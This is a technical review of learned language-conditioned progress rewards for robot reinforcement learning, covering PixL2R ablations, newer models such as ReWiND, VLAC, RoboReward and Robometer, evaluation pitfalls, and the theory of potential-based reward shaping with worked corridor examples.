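Adding the language reward to the sparse reward increased the number of successes (p = 0.007), as did adding it to the dense reward (p = 0.034). With the dense reward, the mean rose 60%, from 79.4 to 126.9 successful episodes per run.

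These p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods scenario by scenario. Before the test, the researchers divided each scenario's results by the best mean that any reward achieved there, so an easy scenario with many successes could not dominate. The means of 79.4 and 126.9 were not scaled this way, so easy scenarios could still dominate them. The scaling is an improvement on the LEARN experiment, where a single easy task may have produced most of the difference between the averages.

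The gain is also relative to a low starting point. A run of 500,000 steps contains at least 1,000 episodes, so 126.9 successes mean that even with the language reward, the arm failed in at least 87% of its attempts during training.

With this choice of scenarios, the experiment shows only that PixL2R helps where the sparse reward alone is not enough and a dense reward is known to work. It doesn't show whether PixL2R would help in the other 23 scenarios. In the easy ones, the extra reward could be unnecessary or even slow the agent down, while help would be most valuable in the hard ones.

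The selection may also have slightly biased the comparisons. A scenario was more likely to qualify if its 15 sparse runs happened to go badly, and Goyal and colleagues appear to have used the same runs as the baseline for the language reward. If so, new runs would tend to beat that baseline even without help from language. The bias goes the other way for the dense reward, because a scenario was more likely to qualify if its dense runs happened to go well. The effect is probably small, because if the sparse and dense rewards had been equally good everywhere, a 5% threshold would have let through only about one of the 39 scenarios by chance.

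Surprisingly, a score learned from video and a few hundred sentences improved on rewards that people had written specifically for these tasks. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the hand-written rewards were not very good, since each contains parameters that need tuning. Later evidence supports their suspicion. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the designers of Meta-World wrote a reward for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, then adapted it for the other tasks. A new set of rewards later replaced these. McLean and colleagues compared the two sets using several algorithms that learn many tasks at once, and every algorithm did worse with the original rewards.

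That comparison is only indirect evidence here. McLean and colleagues attribute the difference largely to reward scales that vary across tasks, which matters less when each policy learns a single task, as in the PixL2R experiment. Still, the result that language improves on dense rewards applies only to the original set of rewards, and PixL2R might not improve on a better hand-written reward.

### Which parts of the model mattered

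Goyal and colleagues also trained five variants of PixL2R, each with one part removed or changed, and added their rewards to the dense reward in the same 16 scenarios. The p-values compare each variant with the dense reward alone.

| Reward | Mean successful episodes | p-value against dense |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward only | 79.4 | – |
| Dense + full PixL2R | 126.9 | 0.034 |
| Last frame only | 133.5 | 0.011 |
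| Word order ignored | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
| Frame order ignored | 78.4 | 0.96 |
| One camera view | 100.4 | 0.38 |
| Classification target | 102.0 | 0.64 |

Two simpler variants had more successes than the full model. One scores only the most recent frame instead of the whole sequence. The other averages the word vectors, so "push the green button" and "button green the push" produce the same result. Their leads of 5% and 9% are too small to show that they are better, and Goyal and colleagues did not test them against the full model. But these results give no sign that the full model gained from word order or earlier frames.

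Word order was unnecessary, probably because the descriptions are short and mention one object, so the words "green" and "button" are usually enough to identify the task. Order would matter for an instruction like "push the block towards the button", but the workers had little reason to write one.

Goyal and colleagues also measured how strongly the network's error responds to small changes in each word's vector, scaling the values so that the most influential word in each description has a value of 1. In "push the green button", "green" has a value of 1.00, "button" 0.94, "push" 0.53 and "the" 0.30. The verb matters much more in "turn on the faucet", where "turn" has a value of 0.94 and "on" 1.00. They explain that the arm can only push the button but can turn the faucet on or off, so the verb is informative for the faucet. The network seems to have learned this distinction although the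 pairing rule gave it few direct contrasts between two tasks for the same object. These values measure only how much a word influences the score, and that influence can be in the wrong direction.

The two results on frames are harder to reconcile. Averaging the frame vectors, which discards their order, removed the entire benefit. Goyal and colleagues explain that a network cannot infer the direction of movement from unordered frames. But it cannot infer direction from a single frame either, and the variant that used only the last frame did very well.

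A more likely explanation is that averaging gives the newest frame too little weight. With 13 frames, it contributes a thirteenth of the average. In a 500-step episode, which leaves 50 frames after thinning, it contributes a fiftieth. LEARN's action counts have the same problem. The last-frame variant avoids it, and the LSTM can learn to give recent frames more weight. If this is right, the network mainly needs information about the arm's current position.

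One frame can be enough for pressing a button, because it shows how close the gripper is and whether the button has gone in. It would not be enough for "press the green button twice", since the arm looks the same after the first press as after the second. Goyal and colleagues caution that the result depends on the domain. The distinction also matters for later evidence, because Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, re-tested PixL2R in other environments with a version that receives only the current frame.

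Using one camera instead of three reduced the mean to 100.4, even though Goyal and colleagues chose the best single-camera model from 24 networks, eight for each view, and the best full model from only eight. This fits their view that a single camera too often fails to show what matters.

The classification target gave a similar mean, 102.0, which is 28% more than the dense reward alone. Its p-value of 0.64 suggests that most of this increase came from a few scenarios. The result agrees with the earlier finding that partial videos are hard to classify, but it does not establish that regression is better. Only the regression variant differs significantly from the dense reward, and this does not show that the two variants differ significantly from each other.

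Another reason for caution is that each of these rows depends on a single trained progress model, whose rewards the researchers used in all 240 policy runs (16 scenarios with 15 runs each). If that model happened to turn out unusually good or bad, it would affect all 240 runs, and the p-values do not account for this. Differences of 5% or 9% between rows could easily disappear if the progress models were retrained.

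### New layouts, familiar tasks

Goyal and colleagues present PixL2R as a model that they train once and then use for many later tasks. They tested it only on the same 13 tasks that appeared in the training videos. The test scenarios had new layouts and descriptions, but for each one the network had trained on 79 others with the same object and goal.

Of the 264 different words in the whole collection, 248 occur in the training descriptions. A test instruction could therefore describe a task in a new way, but it rarely contained a word without a trained vector.

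This is still more than LEARN could have done. It may be enough for an engineer whose tasks are fixed but whose table is laid out differently each time. It does not show what happens when the instruction is "press the red lever" and the training videos only show levers being pulled. Goyal and colleagues propose testing such new combinations of familiar objects and actions next.

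## How newer progress models are trained and what they output

PixL2R learned to connect words with pictures from about a thousand simulated videos and a few hundred sentences. Many newer progress models start from a vision-language model, a large network that already relates images to text, which researchers train further on recordings of many robots. Such a model has a better chance of scoring "press the red lever" sensibly without training on videos of that task. Researchers still have to decide what score it should learn to give.

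In a July 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues separate three choices: what the model takes as input, what it outputs, and where its training labels come from.

### Inputs and outputs

A progress model that receives only the current camera frame is fast, but frames from different stages of a task can look alike. A history of frames helps the model tell these stages apart but takes longer to process at every step. A model can also compare frames from before and after a movement to judge, for example, whether a robot arm has moved closer to a green button.

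A progress model can output an absolute score, such as 0.6 when the arm is 60% of the way to its target. It can also output a signed change, such as +0.1 for an approach and −0.1 for a retreat, or a ranking of two attempts. Reinforcement learning needs numerical rewards, so developers must first convert rankings into numbers. Signed changes can be used directly, but their errors add up. If each of 100 estimates is 0.005 too high, the total is 0.5 too high.

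Four models from 2025 and 2026 combine these options in different ways.

| Model | Input | Main training labels | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Video so far | Elapsed time, falling when the video runs backwards | Score from 0 to 1 at each step |
| VLAC | Two frames | Signed time between the frames | Signed change |
| RoboReward | Video of a whole attempt | Scores from a written rubric | One score from 1 to 5 |
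| Robometer | Video so far, or two videos | Elapsed time and comparisons of attempts | Score from 0 to 1 at each step, chance of success, and which video is better |

### Elapsed time as a label

People can judge progress well, including details such as whether a grip is secure, but having them score every frame of thousands of videos is expensive. The most common automatic method labels frames by elapsed time, so frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames gets the label t/T.

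This label takes no extra work to produce, but like PixL2R's regression target, it measures time rather than progress. Suppose a demonstration of "press the green button" lasts 100 frames, the robot stays still from frame 30 to frame 70, and the press takes two frames. The label rises by 0.4 during the wait and by only 0.02 during the press.

What a network learns from these labels depends on its input. A network that sees only the current frame cannot distinguish the start of the wait from the end, so its squared error is smallest when it outputs the average label, 0.5, throughout. Receiving the whole history helps a network tell stages apart, but it also makes the flaw in the labels easier to learn, because the network can count frames and reproduce the false rise.

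In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a transformer, which normally receives a marker for each frame's position in the sequence. The network could predict progress from these markers alone by counting frames, so they marked only the first frame to discourage this.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, address waiting more directly. Their model, VLAC, compares frame i with another frame Δt steps away, and the label is

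c = Δt/(T − i).

The label is the share of the remaining time that passes between the two frames. From frame 40 to frame 70 of 100, it is 30/60 = 0.5. From frame 70 back to frame 40, it is −30/30 = −1. If the two images differ by less than 1%, the researchers set the label to 0, so two frames from the same pause count as no progress.

The correction is only partial. A pair that spans the wait, such as frames 20 and 80, still has the label 60/80 = 0.75. Without the wait, the same images would be frames 20 and 40 of a 60-frame video, with the label 20/40 = 0.5. The rule can also err in the other direction, because the last centimetre of a button press may hardly change the image.

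Recordings that run too long cause a similar problem. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note that operators sometimes keep recording for several frames after the robot has finished. If the task is to press a button, the first frames that show it fully pressed then get labels below 1. The researchers inspected ten recordings from each data source to estimate when the task ended.

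### Backward videos and wrong instructions

Successful demonstrations contain few setbacks, so a network trained only on them could learn to output a rising score for almost anything. Zhang, Luo and colleagues create setbacks by rewinding videos. They play a video forwards to frame i, then play some of the preceding frames in reverse. The label for the j-th reversed frame is (i − j)/T, where T is the number of frames in the original video. If they rewind a 100-frame video by 20 frames from frame 60, the label rises to 0.6 and falls back to 0.4. The new video shows the arm approaching the green button and then retreating. VLAC's training data include each pair of frames in both orders, which has a similar effect.

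Rewinding only produces failures that retrace a successful path, so the arm never misses the button or presses the red one beside it. Some rewound videos are physically impossible. The ReWiND team expects no harm from this because a real robot will never produce such videos, but Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that implausible failures can introduce flaws for an agent to exploit.

ReWiND and VLAC also create failure examples by using the wrong instruction, and neither gives these examples partial credit. ReWiND pairs some videos with another task's instruction and labels every frame 0. VLAC swaps the instruction in 5% of its training pairs and sets the progress change to 0.

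*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit. A vision-language model describes a successful video, and language models write other instructions that the video fulfils partly or not at all. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" counts as partly done and "clean the pot on the stove" as not done. Scores follow a rubric in which 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement.

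The researchers also cut successful videos short and score them with the same rubric. If a video stops just before the green button goes down, its label depends on the final state, whereas PixL2R's target would be close to 1. A vision-language model checks the generated labels. The training data also include real robot attempts that human evaluators scored from 0 to 100. The researchers converted these scores to the five levels.

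To test whether the artificial failures helped, Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model with and without them. On test videos, its scores were off by an average of 0.85 levels with the full training data, 1.08 without the shortened videos, and 1.45 without either the shortened videos or the invented instructions. But on the real attempts with human scores, the error was about 0.8 in all three cases. The gain therefore comes from test examples based on successful demonstrations, many of which had been cut short or paired with new instructions, as in the training data. The experiment does not show that artificial failures help a model judge real ones, though the real attempts may have left little room for improvement because all three versions had trained on similar ones.

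### Comparing failed attempts with successful ones

Robots produce failed attempts whenever they practise, but these are hard to label. An arm may reach the green button, slip off and end up beside the faucet, so elapsed time does not measure its progress. Liang and colleagues pair a failed attempt with a successful one for the same instruction and label only which is better, which avoids scoring the failure frame by frame. Other pairs contrast a video that matches the instruction with one that does not, or a normal video with a rewound one.

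The Robometer model trains on pairs of eight-frame videos. Equal lengths prevent it from using length as a clue to quality. If p is the model's probability that the first video is better, the loss is −log p when the first is better and −log(1 − p) when the second is better. Training minimises the sum of this loss and the losses for the progress scores and success predictions.

The agent's reward comes from the progress score, but the unlabelled failures provide no target scores for training. Training on comparisons can improve the progress score only indirectly, through the network that produces both outputs. The researchers therefore had to test whether learning to make better comparisons also improved the progress score.

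### Results in policy learning

The table compares success rates on real robots before and after reinforcement learning with each model's reward.

| Model | Tasks and training | Before | After | Alternative reward, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Five tasks, one hour | 12% | 68% | Video-Language Critic: 10% |
| VLAC | Four tasks, up to 200 episodes | about 30% | about 90% | – |
| RoboReward 8B | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel, 6,000 steps | 5% | 50% | Human: 75%; Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5: 10% |
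| Robometer | One single-stage task, 10,000 steps | 20% | 85% | RoboReward 4B: 55% |

The robots, tasks and learning algorithms differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. VLAC's row compares the trained policy only with the policy before training, so it shows that the whole system learned, but not how much the progress reward contributed.

RoboReward has the most informative baseline because a person judging success is close to the best possible reward. On a second task, opening a drawer, RoboReward raised success from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% for human rewards and 45% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for reasoning about robot tasks. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so RoboReward and human rewards differ by only two successes on this task. RoboReward rewards the agent only at the end of an attempt, giving credit for a near miss but no feedback while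 the arm is moving.

Robometer's advantage over RoboReward may partly reflect how Liang and colleagues used RoboReward. They chose its smaller version, which slightly outperformed the larger one in their own ranking test but was less accurate on Lee and colleagues' benchmark. They also used its scores as rewards during attempts and to decide when the task was complete, although Lee and colleagues had trained it to score whole attempts.

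All four policies in the table had already learned from demonstrations, unlike the agents that Goyal and colleagues trained with LEARN and PixL2R. The results are therefore weak evidence about an arm that starts with random movements. Liang and colleagues came closer to that case by training policies from scratch on two simulated tasks. With rewards from a version of Robometer trained on related simulated tasks, the policies learned two to four times as efficiently as with the sparse reward. The researchers had picked tasks that policies could eventually learn almost perfectly from the sparse reward, so the experiment measures learning speed, not whether Robometer can help an agent that would otherwise learn nothing.

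ReWiND's simulated experiment trained policies on eight new Meta-World tasks after they had practised on 20 others. With only a reward for success, their success rates were still near zero after 100,000 steps. Adding ReWiND's score raised the rate to 79%, about twice that of Video-Language Critic, an earlier model trained to give later frames higher scores. These rates are averages that leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

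### Why frame order is a weak test

Researchers often test a progress model on successful videos by measuring the correlation between its scores and the order of the frames. The correlation is 1 if the score rises steadily from start to finish. A program that only counts frames would also achieve a correlation of 1, without using the images or the instruction. If its count were used as a reward, the reward would increase over time regardless of what the arm did.

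The risk is greater in reinforcement learning because the agent searches for behaviour with a high score. If the model overrates some kind of failure, the agent is rewarded for repeating it, and successful videos contain no examples that would expose the error.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that marking the position of every frame, instead of only the first, improved the correlation with frame order on new tasks from 0.79 to 0.85. But it made the model worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, with the rank correlation falling from 0.82 to 0.71. They suspect that the model had learned to predict rising scores whatever the video showed.

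Robometer's results show the same gap more clearly. Liang and colleagues trained three versions of it and tested them on newly recorded videos from unfamiliar scenes. The videos show six kinds of robot or hand, three of which were not in the training data.

| Training | Correlation with frame order | Ranking of attempts | Mean score gap, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
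| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The three versions order frames almost equally well. The ranking column gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The first version orders frames very well, but its final score for a failure is on average only 0.08 lower than for a success. The table also shows that comparisons improve the progress score, though even the best version gets nearly one pair in five wrong.

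### Tests with failures, reversals and other instructions

To test ReWiND on realistic failures, Zhang, Luo and colleagues used videos from various stages of other agents' training, since agents make different mistakes from people giving demonstrations. Video-Language Critic's scores followed frame order fairly well on successful videos (rank correlation 0.62), but its correlation for ranking attempts was −0.18, so it tended to score worse attempts higher.

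Even this test does not reliably predict which reward will produce better policies. A fine-tuned version of LIV, an older model, scored 0.47 at ranking the attempts, much better than Video-Language Critic, but produced less successful policies in the simulated experiment. Lee and colleagues found a closer relationship on three simulated tasks, where the accuracy of a model's scores on held-out attempts correlated at 0.83 with the success of the resulting policies.

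Playing a video in reverse reveals a model that only counts frames, because its output rises in either direction. Zhai and colleagues combine the correlations for forward and reversed videos into a single measure. With one example recording as a guide, VLAC scored 0.89 on this measure for successful attempts and 0.44 for failed ones. The lower score for failures is desirable because a failed attempt should not look like steady progress. Some rise in predicted progress is still reasonable, since the arm may get close to the button before it misses.

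In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs no progress labels. They give an existing vision-language model a video and a statement that the video shows the robot completing the instruction. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True". To test whether the instruction affects the score, they kept the videos the same and changed the instructions. For 150 successful videos, the mean score was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks, equivalent to typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The instruction clearly affects the score, but 19% for a finished task shows that the score is not a literal chance of success.

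Chen and colleagues also tested how well models match 20 videos to their instructions. TOPReward scored 0.42 and Robometer 0.15, where chance is 0.05 and a perfect score is 1. But in Liang and colleagues' tests, Robometer did much better than TOPReward, whose correlation with frame order was only about 0.4, compared with roughly 0.9 in Chen and colleagues' tests with a similar underlying model. The videos differ and TOPReward is sensitive to its prompt format, which may explain part of the disagreement. Each team's model did better in that team's tests, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

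TOPReward's policy result is also weaker evidence that a score is safe to optimise, because the policy imitated human demonstrations and did not search for new behaviour that would raise the score. TOPReward used the score to give some steps of the demonstrations more weight during training, which beat plain imitation on all six tasks.

Reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns reward, so a reward model that neglects the instruction can cause real trouble. In Liang and colleagues' robot experiment, RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt as a success and reinforced the mistake, even though RoboReward's correlation with frame order on unseen successful videos was 0.88. In the two-button example, the equivalent error would be giving full reward for pressing the red button. To catch this error, a test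 should pair a video of the green button with "press the red button", because an instruction about a faucet would be too easy to reject.

These tests all use videos that researchers collected beforehand, but an agent keeps changing its behaviour in response to the score, so it may eventually find a failure that no test video contains. A stricter test would be to train an agent on the score for a long time and check whether its actual success rate keeps rising with the score.

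## Why potential-based shaping keeps the same optimal policies

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping rewards don't change which policies are optimal. The best policies for pressing the green button therefore remain the best, however badly the learned score Φ measures progress.

### The theorem

Take any MDP and add a shaping reward F to its task reward, leaving everything else as it was. Ng and colleagues proved that if some function Φ of the state satisfies

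F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every move from a state s to a state s′, the MDP has the same optimal policies with F as without it. They also proved a converse. If no such Φ exists, there is at least one choice of task reward and transition probabilities for which adding F makes every previously optimal policy suboptimal.

Φ can be inaccurate or even nonsensical, but it must depend only on the state, which for a progress score includes the episode so far. The γ in the formula must be the agent's discount factor. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the original theorem applies only to tasks that never end and tasks that end in a single absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where it earns no further reward.

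### Adding up the shaping rewards

Suppose that an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The return multiplies the second shaping reward by γ and the third by γ², so together they contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)].

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. They cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). In an episode with T actions, the same cancellation removes every state between the first and the last:

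total shaping = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because s₀ is set before it acts. It can influence γ^T Φ(s_T) by choosing where and when the episode ends. If the terminal potential is zero, this term disappears and the total is −Φ(s₀) for every episode. In a task that never ends, γ^T approaches zero as T grows, so the term also disappears if Φ is bounded.

From a given starting state s₀, the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every sequence of states, so their expected total is also the same when transitions are random. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's expected return from s₀ by Φ(s₀). A policy that was better than another by 0.1 is still better by 0.1, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

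The argument also works from any later state s, because the rest of the episode is like a new episode that starts there. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. With shaping, this value becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action in s doesn't change.

### A five-cell corridor

This example simplifies the robot's table to a corridor of five cells. The gripper starts in cell 1 and can step forward, step back or stand still. Entering cell 5 presses the green button, which earns the task reward of 1 and ends the episode. Cells 1 to 4 have potentials 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the terminal potential is 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards are as follows.

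| Cell | Potential | Step forward | Stand still | Step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.025 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.175 | −0.05 | −0.275 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.075 | −0.3 |

The step from cell 4 to cell 5 completes the task but has the lowest shaping reward in the table, −0.75. The agent also receives the task reward of 1 on that step, so the total reward for the press is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

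On the direct route, the gripper takes four steps forward. Its discounted shaping rewards are

0.225 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.175 − 0.729 × 0.75 = 0.

The task reward adds 0.9³ = 0.729, which is the whole return.

If the gripper instead moves from cell 1 to 2 to 3, back to 2, then through 3 and 4 to the button, the shaping rewards are 0.225, 0.2, −0.275, 0.2, 0.175 and −0.75. Their discounted sum is again 0. The task reward arrives two steps later than on the direct route, so its discounted value is only 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. The direct route therefore has a higher return by the same margin as it would without shaping.

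The detour from cell 2 to cell 3 and back adds a discounted shaping reward of 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.275 = −0.0475. It also delays all later rewards by two steps. Without the detour, the shaping rewards from cell 2 to the end of the episode add up to −0.25. With the delay, they add up to 0.81 × −0.25 = −0.2025, which is higher by 0.0475. This difference exactly offsets the detour's negative reward, so the totals are equal.

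Hovering doesn't increase the total reward either. If the gripper moves to cell 4 and stays there forever, it first collects about 0.547 in discounted shaping rewards. It then receives a shaping reward of −0.075 at every step, and the discounted sum of these penalties cancels the initial gain. If the agent instead received the raw score at every step, it could keep accumulating reward by hovering.

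### The circling bicycle and the vibrating soccer robot

Ng and colleagues motivated their theorem with two agents that exploited their shaping rewards. One, from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), was a cyclist that rode in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards a goal but never penalised for riding away.

The corridor shows how little it takes to cause this. Replace the potential-based reward with a bonus of 0.25 for each step forward within cells 1 to 4, and charge nothing for stepping back. The direct route now returns

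0.25 + 0.225 + 0.2025 + 0.729 ≈ 1.41.

But if the gripper goes to cell 4 and then moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever, its return is about 1.54, so the best policy is now to never press the button.

In a similar case, described by Forbes and colleagues, a soccer robot received a reward whenever it touched the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly without playing soccer. A potential can encourage contact without this loophole. Let Φ be 0.5 while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, making contact gives a shaping reward of 0.45, and breaking contact one step later gives −0.5, which discounts to −0.45, so the two rewards sum to zero.

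Penalizing backward steps does not guarantee the same optimal policies if the formula omits γ. Practitioners sometimes skip this discount, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). In the corridor, a step forward would then add 0.25 to the reward and a step back would subtract 0.25. Because the penalty comes a step later, it is discounted, and a round trip between cells 1 and 2 yields 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.025. That is too little to compete with pressing the button here.

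The converse still allows other bonuses to preserve the optimal policies in some tasks. For example, if pressing the button gave a reward of 2 instead of 1, pressing it would be the best policy even with the bonus of 0.25 for forward steps. But someone has to know the task well enough to check this. Ng and colleagues' result is about a designer who lacks that knowledge and wants a formula that is safe for any task reward and any transition probabilities.

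*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner et al., 2022) shows that potential-based shaping is still the only kind of reward that is safe to add even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of one particular task. These include changes that are not potential-based, such as doubling the reward for the press when nothing else is rewarded.

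### A wrong potential can still slow learning

The theorem does not bound how long an agent takes to find an optimal policy, and an agent that has never pressed the button is still far from finding one.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping does in the meantime. He analyses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After an action, the algorithm moves the estimate a little way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The gap between the two is the error. With shaping, it is

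r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where r is the task reward and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate in the next state. Grouping the terms differently gives

r + γ max[Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

This is the error of a second agent that receives no shaping rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates. If the two agents have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, so their estimates always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so an agent that chooses actions by comparing their estimates, as nearly all Q-learning agents do, behaves identically in both cases.

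The potential is a first guess at the value of each state. In the corridor, the guess is 0 for cell 1 and 0.25 for cell 2. Suppose the agent completely replaces the old estimate at each correction. After one step forward from cell 1, the estimate for that action is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, while the untried alternative is still at 0. The agent prefers to step forward from then on, long before it first presses the button. Without shaping, all the estimates would stay at 0 until the agent pressed the button.

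If the potentials are reversed, so that cells 1 to 4 have 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, a step forward from cell 1 has an estimate of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while standing still has an initial estimate of 0.75. Each time the agent stands still, that estimate falls by 10%. After five attempts it is below 0.45, and the agent prefers to move. At γ = 0.99, this takes 42 attempts. Real agents need many more because they correct their estimates only partly at each step. Pressing the button is still the optimal policy throughout, but a fixed training budget may run out before the agent learns it.

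Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other algorithms that learn from the difference between successive estimates. The result does not directly apply to the experiments with LEARN and PixL2R, which use PPO, because PPO adjusts a policy rather than choosing actions from a table of estimates. The result also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. But the practical warning still applies, since LEARN's shaping reward slowed learning in task 14, where its scores correlated poorly with the instructions.

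Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested the effect of errors in a potential. Their method gives a vision-language model the goal in words and two camera images, and asks which image is closer to the goal. A network trained on the answers supplies the potential. To control the error rate, they also replaced the vision-language model with a program that computed the correct answer and flipped it with a chosen probability.

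They ran this test on a simulated door-opening task, with 20 runs per setting. When most or all of the answers were wrong, the agent did worse at first than with the sparse reward alone, but it still learned the task. The theorem alone does not guarantee this, because the agent also had to find the open door by exploring. Even the agents with entirely wrong answers eventually overtook those with only the sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko suspect that a misleading potential can still make exploration more systematic. Learning was clearly faster once 60% of the answers were right.

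In the same study's button-pressing task, the vision-language model answered correctly only 59% of the time, while always choosing the same image would score 49.5%. Agents with the potential-based reward still learned faster than agents with a hand-written dense reward. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, learns a score from the same kind of answers but uses the score itself as the reward. Even combined with the sparse reward, it interfered with learning to press the button. With five runs per method, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the comparison is fairly direct because the two methods differ mainly in the reward formula.

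Müller and Kudenko also keep the potential below 0.9. The final step of an episode subtracts the last potential, so a potential close to 1 would cancel nearly all of the task reward when the agent succeeds. PixL2R's training target is about 0.96 five frames before the end of a 130-frame video. If the potential had that value and the terminal potential were zero, an agent that pressed the button from there would receive a combined reward of only 0.04. Pressing would still be optimal, but the agent would get only a weak signal that it had succeeded.

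### Adding a constant to the potential

Two potentials that differ only by a constant can still produce different shaping rewards. An agent that stays in the same state receives γΦ − Φ, or −(1 − γ)Φ, at each step. At γ = 0.99, that is +0.01 where Φ = −1 and −0.01 where Φ = +1.

More generally, adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state changes each reward by (γ − 1)c, except on the final step. This matters for learned scores because their range is largely set by convention. For example, adding 1 to LEARN's potential, which runs from −1 to 1, would shift its range to 0 to 2 without changing how actions compare, but at γ = 0.99 it would lower the reward on each non-final step by 0.01.

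*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows when such a constant helps. Suppose all of a Q-learning agent's estimates start at Q₀. When the agent first tries an action, its estimate for that action moves towards the reward plus γQ₀, so the estimate rises if the reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is smaller. If Q₀ is 0, a positive reward makes the action look better than the untried ones, and a negative reward makes it look worse.

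Even a perfect potential can fail this test. Müller and Kudenko set Φ to the true optimal value of each cell in a 25-by-25 grid, which makes the reward 0 for every correct move and negative for every mistake. When the initial value estimates were 1, every action turned out worse than estimated, so the agent had to keep trying them all. When they were −1, even a mistake looked better than an untried action, so the agent tended to repeat it. Neither agent learned the route within 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked much better, though performance took a while to settle. They report the best result for a start at 0.01, but their explanation requires a value slightly below zero, so the printed number is probably missing a minus sign.

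Instead of changing the initial estimates, a designer can shift the potential. To add b to each ordinary reward, Müller and Kudenko add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, with

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − (the task reward for an ordinary step).

In a sparse task with initial estimates of 0, both terms are 0 and no shift is needed. One test of the rule used a grid with γ = 0.95, a reward only at the goal, and a potential based on the distance to it. For initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1, only the matching values of b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. Because this potential was a perfect guide to the goal, the failures with other values came from the constant alone.

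The rule worked less well when each step had a reward of −1. With initial estimates of 0, b is then 1, and the rule lowers every potential by 1/0.05 = 20. This adds 1 to the reward for every step before the last, which cancels the −1, and adds 20 to the reward for the last step. The discounted additions sum to exactly 20 over an episode of any length, so the optimal policy does not change. But the agent receives a large reward wherever an episode stops, including at the time limit of 250 steps. Some runs learned the route very quickly, while others kept returning to a cell where time had once run out.

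Müller and Kudenko found the same general pattern with neural networks. In Cart Pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, each step earns a reward of 1, so b should be negative under the rule. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster than an agent without shaping, while those with a positive b hardly learned. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and each step earns a reward of -1. Agents found reliable solutions only when b was 0 or 1, and the best solutions came with 1, the value that follows from the rule. These tests used coarse values of b because a network's estimates for unvisited states drift during training, so no constant can match them exactly.

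One problem remains whatever constant is added to the potential. If the potential is positive and rises by a small amount δ, the reward is γ(Φ + δ) − Φ, which is negative whenever δ is less than (1 − γ)Φ/γ. A progress score usually rises in small steps. If γ is 0.99 and the score climbs by 1/130 per frame, as PixL2R's target does in a 130-frame video, each correct movement towards the green button earns a slightly negative reward once the score passes about 0.76. Moving away earns an even lower reward, so the agent can still learn the difference by comparing the two, but it can't tell from the sign of a single reward that a movement was correct. With negative potentials, small retreats earn a positive reward.

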